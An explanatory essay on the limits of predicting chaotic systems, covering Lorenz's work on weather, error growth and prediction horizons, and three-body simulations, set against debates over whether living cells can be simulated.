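# How far chaotic systems can be predicted, and why forecasting weather differs from simulating living cells

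## What it takes to predict or simulate a system

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially on average. Two copies that start almost alike therefore end up in very different states. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came across the effect in the late 1880s while studying three bodies that attract one another by gravity. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found it in small computer models of the atmosphere. It is now the usual explanation of why nobody can forecast the weather on a given day a month ahead. Living cells are also hard to predict, and biologists have begun to simulate whole cells. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists argue that these simulations must fall short because a cell makes itself, which is a separate problem from the growth of small errors.

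### State, rules and initial condition

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the rules, determines what happens next. A simple pendulum (a weight on a rigid rod, swinging in one plane without friction) needs two numbers, the angle θ of the rod and the rate ω at which that angle is changing. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or swinging at full speed.

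The rules are two equations:

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ

Here g is the strength of gravity and L is the length of the rod. To simulate the pendulum, a computer takes the state at one moment, uses the equations to work out how much θ and ω change over the next hundredth of a second, adds those changes, and repeats the process from the new values. The starting state is called the initial condition.

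Suppose someone releases a one-metre pendulum from 10 degrees but records 10.1. The real and calculated pendulums both take about two seconds per swing, and their periods differ by roughly four parts in 100,000. After a thousand swings, more than half an hour later, the calculation is off by about 4% of one swing. The timing error grows in proportion to the time elapsed, so a forecast twice as long needs a measurement about twice as accurate. The pendulum cannot be chaotic because its state consists of only two numbers, its angle and speed, and chaos requires at least three, according to teaching notes from the University of Sydney.

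The atmosphere's state is the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity everywhere at once, and its rules are the laws of moving fluids, heat, radiation and water. Lorenz (2005) describes the standard way to picture such a system, as a single point moving through a "state space" with one dimension for each variable. The pendulum's state space has two dimensions. A model of the atmosphere can only hold values at a finite number of places. The global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) has grid points 9 kilometres apart on 137 levels. By ECMWF's count, that makes over 900 million points, each with several values.

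In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes wrote that forecasting this way requires "a sufficiently accurate knowledge" of the atmosphere's present state and of the laws by which one state develops from another (quoted in Lynch's history of numerical forecasting). Both are hard to obtain. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and finds about 60 million of them fit for use. That is one usable observation a day for every fifteen grid points. Most observations come from satellites, which measure radiation, so temperature and humidity have to be inferred from it. The centre therefore starts from a first guess, its own previous short-range forecast, and adjusts it to fit the new observations while keeping it consistent with the physical laws. This gives the best available estimate of the initial condition,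 with small errors everywhere.

The same terms apply in biology. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes whole-cell models as ones that "propagate the state of an entire cell through time", with chemical and physical interactions as the rules.

### Four things that can defeat a prediction

Lorenz (1965), in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, traced every failed weather forecast to one or more of three causes. The observations may be insufficient, the forecasting procedure may be inadequate, or the atmosphere may not be deterministic, meaning that its past and present do not determine its future. A shortage of computing power should be counted as a separate, fourth cause.

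Lorenz set out to study the prediction errors caused by an inexact starting state. In 1965, a thunderstorm could pass between weather stations undetected, and a hurricane could go unnoticed over the ocean. Satellites have since closed most of those gaps, but some error always remains. A small error hardly matters for the pendulum. In other systems, the benefit of a better measurement depends on how fast errors grow.

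Wrong or missing rules cause errors even when the starting state is known perfectly. The forecasting models of 1965 mostly left out the heat that water vapour and clouds absorb and release. Modern models include it, but they still have to approximate whatever happens between grid points. *Predictability and Chaos* (2003) calls such imperfections "model inadequacy". The rules don't have to be written by hand. ECMWF has run a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, according to its *Integrated Forecasting System* page. The gaps in the rules are larger in biology. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) examines a laboratory-made bacterium stripped down to 438 protein-coding genes, nearly all of which it needs. Biologists do not know what about 15% of those genes do, so a simulation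 can hardly include the effects of the proteins they encode.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Lorenz (1975) noted in *Climatic Predictability* that the large atmospheric models of the day ran at most about a hundred times faster than the weather, which made it hopeless to simulate the thousands of years between a warm period and an ice age. Cell models run slower than real time. In *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, Yates (2026) describes a University of Illinois simulation of JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger relative of the same bacterium, with 493 genes. Its 105-minute cell cycle took six days to compute, about eighty times as long. Unlike the other obstacles, this one can be reduced by faster computers even if nobody learns anything new about the system.

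The remaining cause is chance events, for which the rules give only probabilities, as they do for the decay of a radioactive atom. Even complete knowledge of the present then leaves several futures open. Lorenz thought chance unimportant for the weather forecasts of the time, but he noted that people affect the atmosphere by building lakes and felling forests, so anyone who calls the atmosphere deterministic must say the same of human behaviour. Chance is harder to ignore in a cell, because reactions happen when molecules jostled by heat collide. Some of this chance depends on how detailed the model is. A model that counts molecules without tracking where each one is heading has to treat their collisions as random. A model of every atom might not, but the same uncertainty may then come from not knowing the exact starting state.

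The four causes can also act together. A wrong rule produces a wrong state after one step of the calculation, and that error then grows as a measurement error would. Lorenz admitted in 1965 that he could not say whether better methods would help much while observations were so poor, or whether better observations would help much while methods were so poor. Identifying which of the causes applies to each system, whether three stars, the atmosphere or a bacterium, is still useful because better instruments won't supply a missing rule, and a bad measurement will still limit the prediction on a faster computer.

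### What the prediction is of

A method that cannot predict a particular course of events, such as whether it will rain in Paris on the 20th, may still predict statistics well, such as what an average January there is like. In a 1975 paper, Lorenz described weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at an instant, and climate as the statistics of a large collection of states, regardless of their order. Part of climate is also periodic, like the tides, which Lorenz noted people can predict about as well years ahead as days ahead. This is why people can predict that January in Paris will be colder than July even though the atmosphere is chaotic.

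Forecasting centres predict particular events in the near term, then shift to statistics as they look further ahead. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* describes forecasts of particular events, with probabilities, up to day 15. From day 16 to day 42, the forecasts give the chance that a seven-day period will differ from what is normal for the place and season. Seasonal outlooks then extend up to 13 months ahead.

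Lorenz distinguishes two kinds of statistical prediction. One kind, such as predicting whether next winter will be colder than normal, still depends on the present state, especially on slowly changing parts such as sea surface temperature. The other predicts the effect of changed conditions, such as how the climate would differ if the air held twice as much carbon dioxide, and does not require predicting a particular sequence of weather.

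Other predictions concern an end state. With some friction, the pendulum will end up hanging straight down whatever its initial condition, so predicting this doesn't require following its swings. Predicting the shape of a protein is a more useful example. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which is determined by the sequence of the chain. AlphaFold, a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence without calculating how the chain moves as it folds. This shortcut doesn't work for a whole cell, because a cell left without energy ends up dead, at chemical equilibrium, and biologists want to predict what it does before then.

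### Simulation and realisation

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished between simulating a system and realising one. A simulation reproduces how a system behaves by mapping its observable features onto symbols, while a realisation is itself a system of that kind, a functional replacement that people judge by how well it works. Hubert sets out these definitions in *simulation*.

Two projects from 2026 illustrate the difference between simulating a cell and realising one. When the Illinois model of Syn3A divides, the computer's memory holds a description of two cells, but no new bacterium exists. SpudCell is a physical object that Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart's teams assembled from non-living chemicals. It feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026). It would be a poor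 simulation of any natural bacterium because it divides by its own method. It is a partial realisation of a cell, though Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* says it "is not alive by any definition".

Some simulations actually do what they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really does add. A simulated stomach does not digest food, and people disagree about whether life is more like addition or digestion. According to lecture notes from Indiana University, Pattee holds that a simulation is never a realisation, however good it is, but the notes leave open the possibility that living things might arise within an artificial environment. Forecasting does not require an answer to this question. A weather model is useful although no rain falls inside the computer, and a program that predicted a drug's effect on a cell would be useful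 to a doctor whether or not the program was alive. An argument that no program can be a cell therefore does not by itself show that no program can predict one.

### What a cell is

A cell is a small compartment of crowded, watery fluid inside a membrane, a film two molecules thick made of fatty molecules called lipids. Its hereditary information is in DNA, a long chain built from four kinds of unit. A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein or, less often, a working molecule of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into RNA, and a large molecular machine called the ribosome links amino acids together in the order the RNA specifies. Proteins carry out most of the cell's functions. Many are enzymes, which speed up particular reactions, and others sit in the membrane and carry substances in and out. Metabolism is the network of reactions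 that turns food into energy and building material. A cell that obtains enough of both grows, copies its DNA and divides in two. The textbook *Molecular Biology of the Cell* describes the cell as "a self-replicating collection of catalysts".

Even Syn3A, which is about as simple as cells get, is complicated. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, modelled it as a sphere 400 nanometres across, with about 60,000 proteins, 503 ribosomes and 1.3 million lipids. With the surrounding water, their model represents more than six billion atoms. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* assigns 212 of Syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes to handling genetic information, 143 to metabolism and transport, and only six to processes such as division. The other 91 had no clear function when that paper appeared.

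Arguments about simulating life focus on the membrane and self-reproduction because, in both, the cell depends on things it also makes. Without the membrane to keep enzymes and raw materials together, the cell's reactions would stop, and those reactions produce the membrane's lipids and proteins. Ribosomes make all the cell's proteins, including those in ribosomes. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems (2026)* describes the cell as a process that uses its membrane, enzymes and genetic machinery to build those same structures. A pendulum's swing, by contrast, does not make the rod that guides it. Hurricanes and candle flames are closer to cells, since they keep their form while matter and energy flow through them, but *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry (2023)* argues that organisms also build the structures that channel the flow.

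Real cells are less self-sufficient than this makes them sound. Syn3A takes some of its lipids ready-made from the liquid it grows in. SpudCell depends on its surroundings far more, because its makers have to supply the ribosomes it cannot make. Scientific American reports that something in SpudCell breaks after five generations.

### The two claims

One claim is that chaos limits useful weather forecasts to about two weeks. This limit is called the prediction horizon, the lead time at which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-term averages. Lorenz wrote in 1975 of "an absolute limit of a few weeks" for day-to-day weather. On this account, the limit comes from inexact knowledge of the starting state, and the record of forecasts can provide evidence for or against it.

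The other claim is that cells resist simulation because they produce themselves. *From Maps to Metabolism (2026)* holds that "no purely computational process can replicate this structure". Earlier, Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found no convincing example of a living system inside a computer, and no hard argument that there could not be one. The 2026 claim doesn't give a limit in days. If it is right, exact measurements and unlimited computing power would not help, and the closest of the four causes is missing rules, in the unusual sense that no program could contain them.

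## How small errors grow in chaotic equations

### Lorenz's rounding accident

Lorenz came across chaos while trying to settle an argument about forecasting methods. In the 1950s many meteorologists believed that linear regression, which predicts tomorrow's weather as a weighted sum of today's measurements, could do as well as solving the equations of motion. As Emanuel (2011) describes in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, Lorenz tested this with a simplified computer model of the atmosphere that had 12 variables. He chose settings for which the model's weather never repeated and tried to reproduce that weather by regression, which did badly, as he had expected.

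At one point Lorenz wanted a closer look at part of a run, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and started it again. An hour later the machine had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. Lorenz suspected a faulty vacuum tube. Then he saw that the two runs agreed at first and drifted apart gradually. The differences "steadily doubled in size every four days or so", he recalled in a passage quoted in *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013). The computer worked to six decimal places but printed only three. According to *The butterfly that broke the forecast* (2026), the stored number was 0.506127 and Lorenz typed 0.506.

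The difference of 0.000127 grows to about 0.5, as large as the number itself, after twelve doublings. At four days each, that takes 48 days, which is consistent with Lorenz's memory of the resemblance disappearing "somewhere in the second month".

Emanuel dates the accident to 1961, but *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) dates it to 1959. The earlier date is more likely, because Lorenz described the effect at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960, when someone in the audience asked whether he had tried changing the initial condition slightly. Popular versions, such as *The Fluttering Chaos of the Butterfly Effect* (Halpern, 2026), often have Lorenz using his famous convection equations, which he had not yet written.

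### Three equations that never settle down

Lorenz wanted a simpler example. In 1961 he visited Barry Saltzman, a meteorologist in Hartford, Connecticut, who was modelling a layer of fluid heated from below. In one run of Saltzman's seven-variable model the flow refused to become steady. Four of the variables died away to zero while the other three went on fluctuating, so Lorenz kept only those three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied these equations:

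dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

The fluid turns over in rolls, rising on one side and sinking on the other. X measures how strongly the fluid turns, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease from the bottom of the layer to the top.

In the first equation, σY is the push on the roll from warm fluid rising and cold fluid sinking, and −σX is friction. In the second, rX is the temperature difference created as the roll carries warm fluid up and cold fluid down, and −Y is the loss of that difference as heat leaks across. The term −XZ appears because the roll also mixes the middle of the layer, which leaves less temperature contrast for the roll to carry. In the third equation, XY is this mixing, and −bZ is the heat conduction that undoes it.

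Lorenz set σ, the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its ability to conduct heat, to 10. He set b, which depends on the shape of the rolls, to 8/3. The last constant, r, is the strength of the heating as a multiple of the amount needed to start the fluid turning. Steady turning becomes unstable when r is above about 24.74, and Lorenz set it to 28.

The motion stays within bounds because friction and conduction always win when it becomes violent. To see this, let D be the distance of the state from the point X = 0, Y = 0, Z = 38, where 38 is r + σ. Working out how D² changes, using the three equations, gives

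½ d(D²)/dt = −10X² − Y² − (8/3)Z² + (8/3)(38)Z

The XY and XYZ terms cancel. Far from the central point, the three negative squares outweigh the one term that can be positive, so D shrinks. From Lorenz's starting point, X = 0, Y = 1, Z = 0, D never exceeds about 39.

Each state has exactly one future, so a system that returned exactly to an earlier state would repeat the same loop forever. A bounded system must come very close to states it has visited before. If nearby paths stayed together, the system would then closely follow its earlier path, and its motion would be periodic or nearly so. Lorenz proved this for motion that has settled into its long-run pattern, which is the kind that matters here. So if such motion does not repeat, even approximately, nearby paths must separate.

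He still had to show that his own equations behaved this way. He found that the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determined the height of the next. He then replaced this relation with a simpler one for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number if it is below ½, and otherwise double it and subtract the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, the sequence alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. Starting from 0.201, it is 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, 0.432, 0.864, 0.272, 0.544, 0.912. The difference has doubled at every step, from 0.001 to 0.512, and the second sequence no longer resembles the first. Repeating sequences exist, but the slightest error throws the system off them, and almost every starting number gives a sequence that never repeats.

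Lorenz acknowledged that he had strong evidence from a finite computer run but no proof. Warwick Tucker proved that Lorenz's attractor exists 35 years later, in 1998, according to *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022). An attractor is the set of states to which a system keeps returning. In Lorenz's system, nearby states spread apart in one direction and squeeze together in another so strongly that, by his estimate, a small blob of states keeps only 0.00007 of its volume after one circuit. The blob becomes a thin sheet that stretches and folds back on itself like dough.

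### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. If the initial error is δ₀, then for as long as it stays small its size after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent is defined as the average growth rate, (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀), as the initial error δ₀ shrinks to zero and then the time t grows without limit. The limits must be taken in this order because any fixed initial error eventually grows as large as the attractor and stops growing, so its average growth rate over an endless run would be zero.

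In Lorenz's equations, a small error grows exponentially while the range of possible states stays fixed, so the error eventually becomes as large as that range. Exponential growth alone would not ruin a forecast. Two savings accounts with different balances and the same interest rate also drift apart exponentially, but the gap between them stays the same share of the balance.

The prediction horizon follows from the growth law. Let Δ be the largest error that a forecaster will tolerate, and T the time at which the error reaches it. Then Δ = δ₀ e^(λT). Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

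T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The error doubling time is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. Suppose that errors double every 1.5 days, that the initial error is 1% of the maximum, and that the forecast is useful until the error reaches the maximum. The error has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 10 days. If better instruments cut the initial error to 0.1%, the forecast stays useful for another 3.3 doublings, or 5 days. Each further tenfold cut adds another 5 days.

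In this kind of chaos, a forecast can extend to any length if the initial error is small enough. A 30-day forecast in the example needs an initial error of about one part in a million, and a 60-day forecast needs about one part in a million million. For the pendulum, doubling the length of the forecast only required halving the error.

The formula is only a rough guide to how errors grow. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, wrote that λ is often "little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate" of what forecasters want to know. He described three stages in which errors often grow unusually fast at first, then roughly exponentially, then more slowly as they near their maximum. With a realistic initial error, the exponential stage may hardly occur.

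He illustrated this with another three-variable model, a very crude version of the global atmosphere. Its Lyapunov exponent implied that errors would double about every 15 days, but randomly chosen errors first grew fourfold within days. When he added a thousand small errors to one particular starting state, they doubled about every 4 days for several weeks and then, after day 80, stopped growing for two months. Early growth was also fast at a setting where the model was not chaotic, so a short burst of growth is not evidence of chaos.

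### Why small eddies spoil the forecast for large ones

The horizon formula assumes that all small errors grow at one average rate, but the atmosphere contains both gusts that last seconds and storm systems that last days. Lorenz addressed this range of timescales in 1969 in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. He proposed that some fluids that follow fixed rules are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Within a certain time, two almost identical states of such a fluid become as different as two states picked at random, and shrinking the initial error does not lengthen that time. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that this contradicts the horizon formula, in which a smaller initial error always extends the time over which prediction is possible.

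The argument concerns eddies, the swirls of all sizes in a turbulent fluid. An eddy's turnover time is roughly how long it takes to go round once. Suppose the measurements are perfect except those of the smallest eddies. After about one turnover time, the forecast of those eddies is worthless. The error then spreads to eddies twice as large and ruins their forecast in about one of their own turnover times, and so on up to the largest. The forecast of the largest eddies therefore lasts about as long as the sum of all these turnover times.

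In ordinary turbulence, energy passes from large eddies to small ones at a steady rate, ε. The only speed that can be built from ε and an eddy's size ℓ is (εℓ)^(1/3), apart from a constant factor. The turnover time is the size divided by the speed, so it is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy half as large turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time. If the largest eddy has turnover time T₀, the total is

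T = T₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T₀

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. If the largest eddy turns over in one day, the ten largest sizes contribute 2.68 days, and all the smaller sizes add less than 40 minutes. Observing ever smaller eddies therefore brings almost no benefit after the first few halvings in size.

Lorenz used a more detailed model to calculate the times for 21 sizes of motion. The table gives some of his results, as converted in *Disillusionment and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction* (Mu, Duan and Qin, 2025).

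| Size of motion (wavelength) | How long a forecast of it lasts |
|---|---|
| 38 metres | 2.9 minutes |
| 1.2 kilometres | 13 minutes |
| 39 kilometres | 2.2 hours |
| 1,250 kilometres | 1.1 days |
| 10,000 kilometres | 5.6 days |
| 40,000 kilometres | 16.8 days |

From 39 kilometres upwards, each doubling of the size multiplies the time by between 1.6 and 1.8. The simple argument gives 1.59.

Valadão and colleagues reach the same conclusion by following the size of the error instead of the size of the eddies. In turbulence, an error of size δ has a growth rate of about ε/δ², so small errors grow much faster than large ones. The square of the error increases at a steady rate, which makes the forecast time T proportional to Δ² − δ₀², where Δ is the maximum error and δ₀ is the initial error. A forecast with an initial error of 10% of the maximum lasts 99% as long as one from a perfect measurement.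 By contrast, in the earlier example with a constant growth rate, reducing the initial error from 10% to 1% doubled the forecast from 5 days to 10.

Viscosity smooths out eddies below a certain size, usually millimetres in air, so the series has a last term. Errors too small to disturb even the smallest eddies grow exponentially, and the ordinary horizon formula applies to them, so in principle making them smaller does extend the forecast. But they grow extremely fast. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, the scaling that Valadão and colleagues use implies that gaining another 100 seconds would mean reducing the error by a factor of about 10 to the power 13,700. The random motion of molecules would swamp the measurement long before that, so no instrument could get past the limit, even though it is not strictly absolute for a fluid with viscosity.

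### The energy spectrum and other objections

The figure of 2.7 depends on how energy is shared among eddies of different sizes. Physicists describe this with an energy spectrum, E(k), where the wavenumber k is larger for smaller eddies. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−n), the turnover time is proportional to k^((n−3)/2), a formula given in *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024). Ordinary turbulence has n = 5/3, so its turnover time is proportional to k^(−2/3), the case Lorenz emphasised.

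With n = 3 the exponent is zero, so eddies of every size have the same turnover time and the sum becomes

T = T₀ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …)

This sum grows without limit as the smallest observed size shrinks. Each halving of that size adds another T₀, so a tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 T₀, matching the 3.3 doublings in the horizon formula. Slides on error growth from ECMWF (2017) give the general result that the sum is finite only when n is less than 3.

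The atmosphere has both spectra. According to *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025), n is 3 for large weather systems and 5/3 for smaller ones. On the simple argument, the total is still finite, but longer. If the steep spectrum covers four halvings of size before the shallow one begins, the total is 4 + 2.7 = 6.7 turnover times. Better observations of the large systems would steadily lengthen forecasts until forecasters had to resolve the smaller ones.

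Lorenz's 1969 model used the shallow spectrum even for large weather systems. Rotunno and Snyder, in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), identified this as the main objection to the model, because its equation was for two-dimensional flow, for which both theory and observation favour the steep spectrum. When they generalised the model, predictability was unlimited with the steep spectrum and limited with the shallow one, so Lorenz's limit came from the spectrum he chose. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that when many scales interact in two-dimensional flow, large-scale motion can even become more predictable.

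Mu and colleagues note that the 1969 model's two-dimensional equations cannot represent convection, the rising and sinking of air that produces thunderstorms. Convection could bring in fast-growing errors, so leaving it out could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The model also assumes that the important errors start in the smallest eddies. However, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors dominated the starting states in simulations of two winter storms, and concluded that such errors may often be what limits forecasts of regional weather. If so, better measurements of large features would help, even if the 1969 argument is correct.

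No one has shown that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a fluid with viscosity, behave as Lorenz proposed. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) called this an open question, and Mu and colleagues still described it as unresolved in 2025. The 2014 paper did find evidence of the effect in atmospheric models and real forecasts, but small errors spread quickly to large scales only in some weather situations.

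Lorenz continued to think that small scales would matter. Emanuel reports that when Lorenz later measured error growth in ECMWF's forecasting model, he warned that errors might double faster in finer models, because these would include small features that change quickly. Improvements in forecasts would then eventually level off.

Whether a real butterfly could cause a tornado is a separate dispute. Lorenz's image was a sea gull, and Philip Merilees, who convened a 1972 conference session, supplied the title about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas, according to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026). In the Physics Today letter *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that no butterfly could cause a tornado, because viscosity would damp out such a small disturbance. Valadão and colleagues tested this in a simplified model of turbulence. The disturbance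 shrank at first, often by several orders of magnitude, but then grew exponentially. When they added the random motion of molecules, the disturbance could shrink until it was indistinguishable from that background noise. The model has no spatial layout, so it cannot show what a real wingbeat does. The 1969 argument does not depend on butterflies, however, because every measurement of the atmosphere misses far larger disturbances.

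### Chaos and uncomputability

A chaotic system is hard to predict because nobody knows its initial condition exactly. Given an exact starting state, a computer could calculate the system's path for any finite time, provided it used enough digits and small enough time steps. If errors double every 1.5 days, they double about 243 times in a year, so a one-year calculation needs about 73 extra decimal digits, and a ten-year calculation needs about 730. Carrying that many digits takes a lot of computation but is entirely mechanical, and Lorenz mentioned in 1963 that a program could raise its precision as it ran.

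Even an ordinary calculation, with a fixed number of digits, is informative. Its path soon leaves the exact path from the same starting point, but for a given stretch of time it stays close to the exact path from a slightly different starting point. Mathematicians call this shadowing. Motter and Campbell conclude that Lorenz's rounded run represented his model's behaviour as well as the original run did.

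Uncomputability is a different obstacle to prediction. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that the same limit applies to a simple mechanical system. He described a particle whose motion imitates a computer. The digits of its position serve as the memory, and the motion changes a few digits at a time and shifts the rest along. The particle reaches a certain region if and only if the program stops, so no general procedure can decide whether it will ever get there, even if its starting position is known perfectly.

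We can still calculate where Moore's particle will be after a billion steps. Only the question about all future time is undecidable. Some such questions are easy to answer for Lorenz's equations. The bound on D shows that X will never reach 40 from Lorenz's starting point, although nobody can predict from a rounded measurement which way the fluid will be turning next month. Robert Rosen's claim that organisms cannot be fully simulated is about computability, so finding chaos in cells would not support it.

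### The missing numbers

This mathematics alone does not give the prediction horizon for the real atmosphere. In 1963 Lorenz wrote that "it could be a few days or a few centuries", and Lorenz (1975) repeated that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not give the rate. The horizon formula needs a growth rate and an initial error, and the sum over eddies needs a turnover time and a spectrum, all of which have to come from observations or models of the atmosphere.

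The claim that the atmosphere is unstable rests partly on observation. Lorenz's theorem applies to systems that never repeat, and, as he noted, the atmosphere has not been observed forever, so observations cannot prove that it never repeats. He suggested looking for analogues, which are pairs of past states that differ by no more than the measurement error. If different weather followed the two states, no method using those observations could have forecast both outcomes correctly.

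The estimated limit of weather prediction depends strongly on how fast errors are assumed to double. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the familiar two-week limit originally came from a doubling time of five days in the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early simulation of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error doubles 2.8 times in two weeks, growing sevenfold. If errors doubled every 1.5 days, the same sevenfold growth would put the limit at about four days.

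## The three-body problem as a computed example

Three bodies moving under gravity are a far simpler system than the atmosphere. Their state is only 18 numbers, three for the position and three for the velocity of each body. Newton's law of gravity describes their motion almost exactly, as long as they stay well apart and move much more slowly than light. Astronomers can therefore compute the orbits and measure how fast errors grow without worrying that missing physics is causing the growth.

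### Why two bodies are easy and three are not

For two bodies, let **r** be the arrow from one to the other and r its length. Subtracting one body's equation of motion from the other's leaves a single equation:

d²**r**/dt² = −G(m₁ + m₂) **r**/r³

This is the equation for one object moving round a fixed point, and its solution is a simple curve:

r = p / (1 + e cos θ)

Here θ is the angle round the orbit, p sets the orbit's size, and e, the eccentricity, sets its shape. An eccentricity of 0 gives a circle, and values closer to 1 give longer ellipses. Two bodies that cannot escape each other repeat the same ellipse forever. If a forecaster gets the ellipse's size slightly wrong, the error in the bodies' calculated timing grows in proportion to time, as it does for the pendulum.

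A third body pulls on both of the others, and the pulls change as all three move, so the equations no longer separate. Conservation laws don't supply enough constants to solve them either. Energy, momentum, angular momentum (the amount of rotation in the whole system) and the steady drift of the centre of mass give ten constants. The state of two bodies takes 12 numbers to describe, and the direction in which the ellipse points is an eleventh constant, so only the position along the ellipse remains to be worked out. Three bodies take 18 numbers and have the same ten constants, which leaves eight numbers to be worked out.

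In 1889 Poincaré won a prize from King Oscar II of Sweden for a memoir on a restricted case, in which the third body is too light to affect the other two. Before publication he found a serious mistake in it. He had assumed that the paths leading away from an unstable periodic orbit joined smoothly with the paths leading back to it. In fact they cross, and one crossing implies infinitely many more, in a tangle so fine that neighbouring starting points lead to quite different motions. He also showed that in general no further well-behaved conserved quantity exists to supply the missing constants. Gorodetski and Kaloshin (2026), in *On the Hausdorff dimension of oscillatory motions in three-body problems*, trace the study of this property, called non-integrability, to Poincaré's work.

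The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman nevertheless formally solved the problem in 1912. He wrote the positions of the three bodies as an infinite series that converges for all time, provided the total angular momentum is not zero. His result is compatible with Poincaré's, because Poincaré ruled out a solution by conserved quantities and Sundman's is of another kind. *The paradox of infinitesimal granularity* (Portegies Zwart and Boekholt, 2022) concludes instead that Poincaré was wrong to call the problem unsolvable. Sundman's series converges extremely slowly, however. In 1930 the astronomer David Belorizky estimated that matching the precision of astronomical observations would take about 10^8,000,000 terms.

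### A missing formula is a separate problem

A system can lack a simple formula and still be predictable, or have one and still be unpredictable. The lack of a formula therefore doesn't make the three-body problem unpredictable, although people often say it does. Even for a planet on a two-body ellipse, no simple formula gives its position on a given date. Astronomers find the position by repeated approximation, to as many digits as they like.

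Lorenz's doubling rule is the opposite case. Starting from x₀, the number after n steps is

xₙ = (1/π) arccos(cos(2ⁿπx₀))

This exact formula gives the value after a million steps as directly as the value after one. It doesn't help a forecaster who knows x₀ only to three decimal places, because the factor 2ⁿ doubles the error at every step. Sundman's series would have the same weakness even if it converged quickly. The forecast is limited by how much the motion magnifies an error, which a computer can measure.

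### Running the orbits forwards and back

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, investigated how much accuracy such calculations need. They simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. Two numbers describe the shape of any starting triangle, and the team used a grid covering the whole range of shapes to choose 1,212 triangles. In a typical run, the bodies pass close to one another several times until one gains enough energy to escape, leaving the other two as a pair.

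Nobody knows the right answer to such a calculation in advance, so the team tested whether each run could be reversed. Newton's equations work equally well backwards, so reversing every velocity at the end of a run should make the bodies retrace their paths to the starting triangle. In a computer, small errors grow during the return trip and can send the bodies somewhere else. The team ran each triple until a body escaped, then reversed the velocities and ran it for the same length of time. A triple passed if its bodies returned to their starting positions to about three decimal places. If it failed, the team repeated the run with greater accuracy.

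Ordinary programs carry about 16 digits. The team's program, Brutus, carries as many as the user chooses, which in this experiment was about 300. The team then tightened ε, a setting that controls the error allowed in the calculation, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷⁰. The runs took seven hours on average and the longest took a month. The share of triples that failed, f, fell slowly:

f ≈ 1.4 ε^0.029

About half of the triples fail when ε is 10⁻¹⁶, close to the limit of an ordinary program, and about 1% still fail when it is 10⁻⁷⁰. Every ten extra digits of accuracy only halve the number of failures, because triples differ enormously in how much they magnify an error before they break up. A calculation can follow a triple to the end only if the magnification is less than about 1/ε, and a few triples magnify errors more than 10⁷⁰ times.

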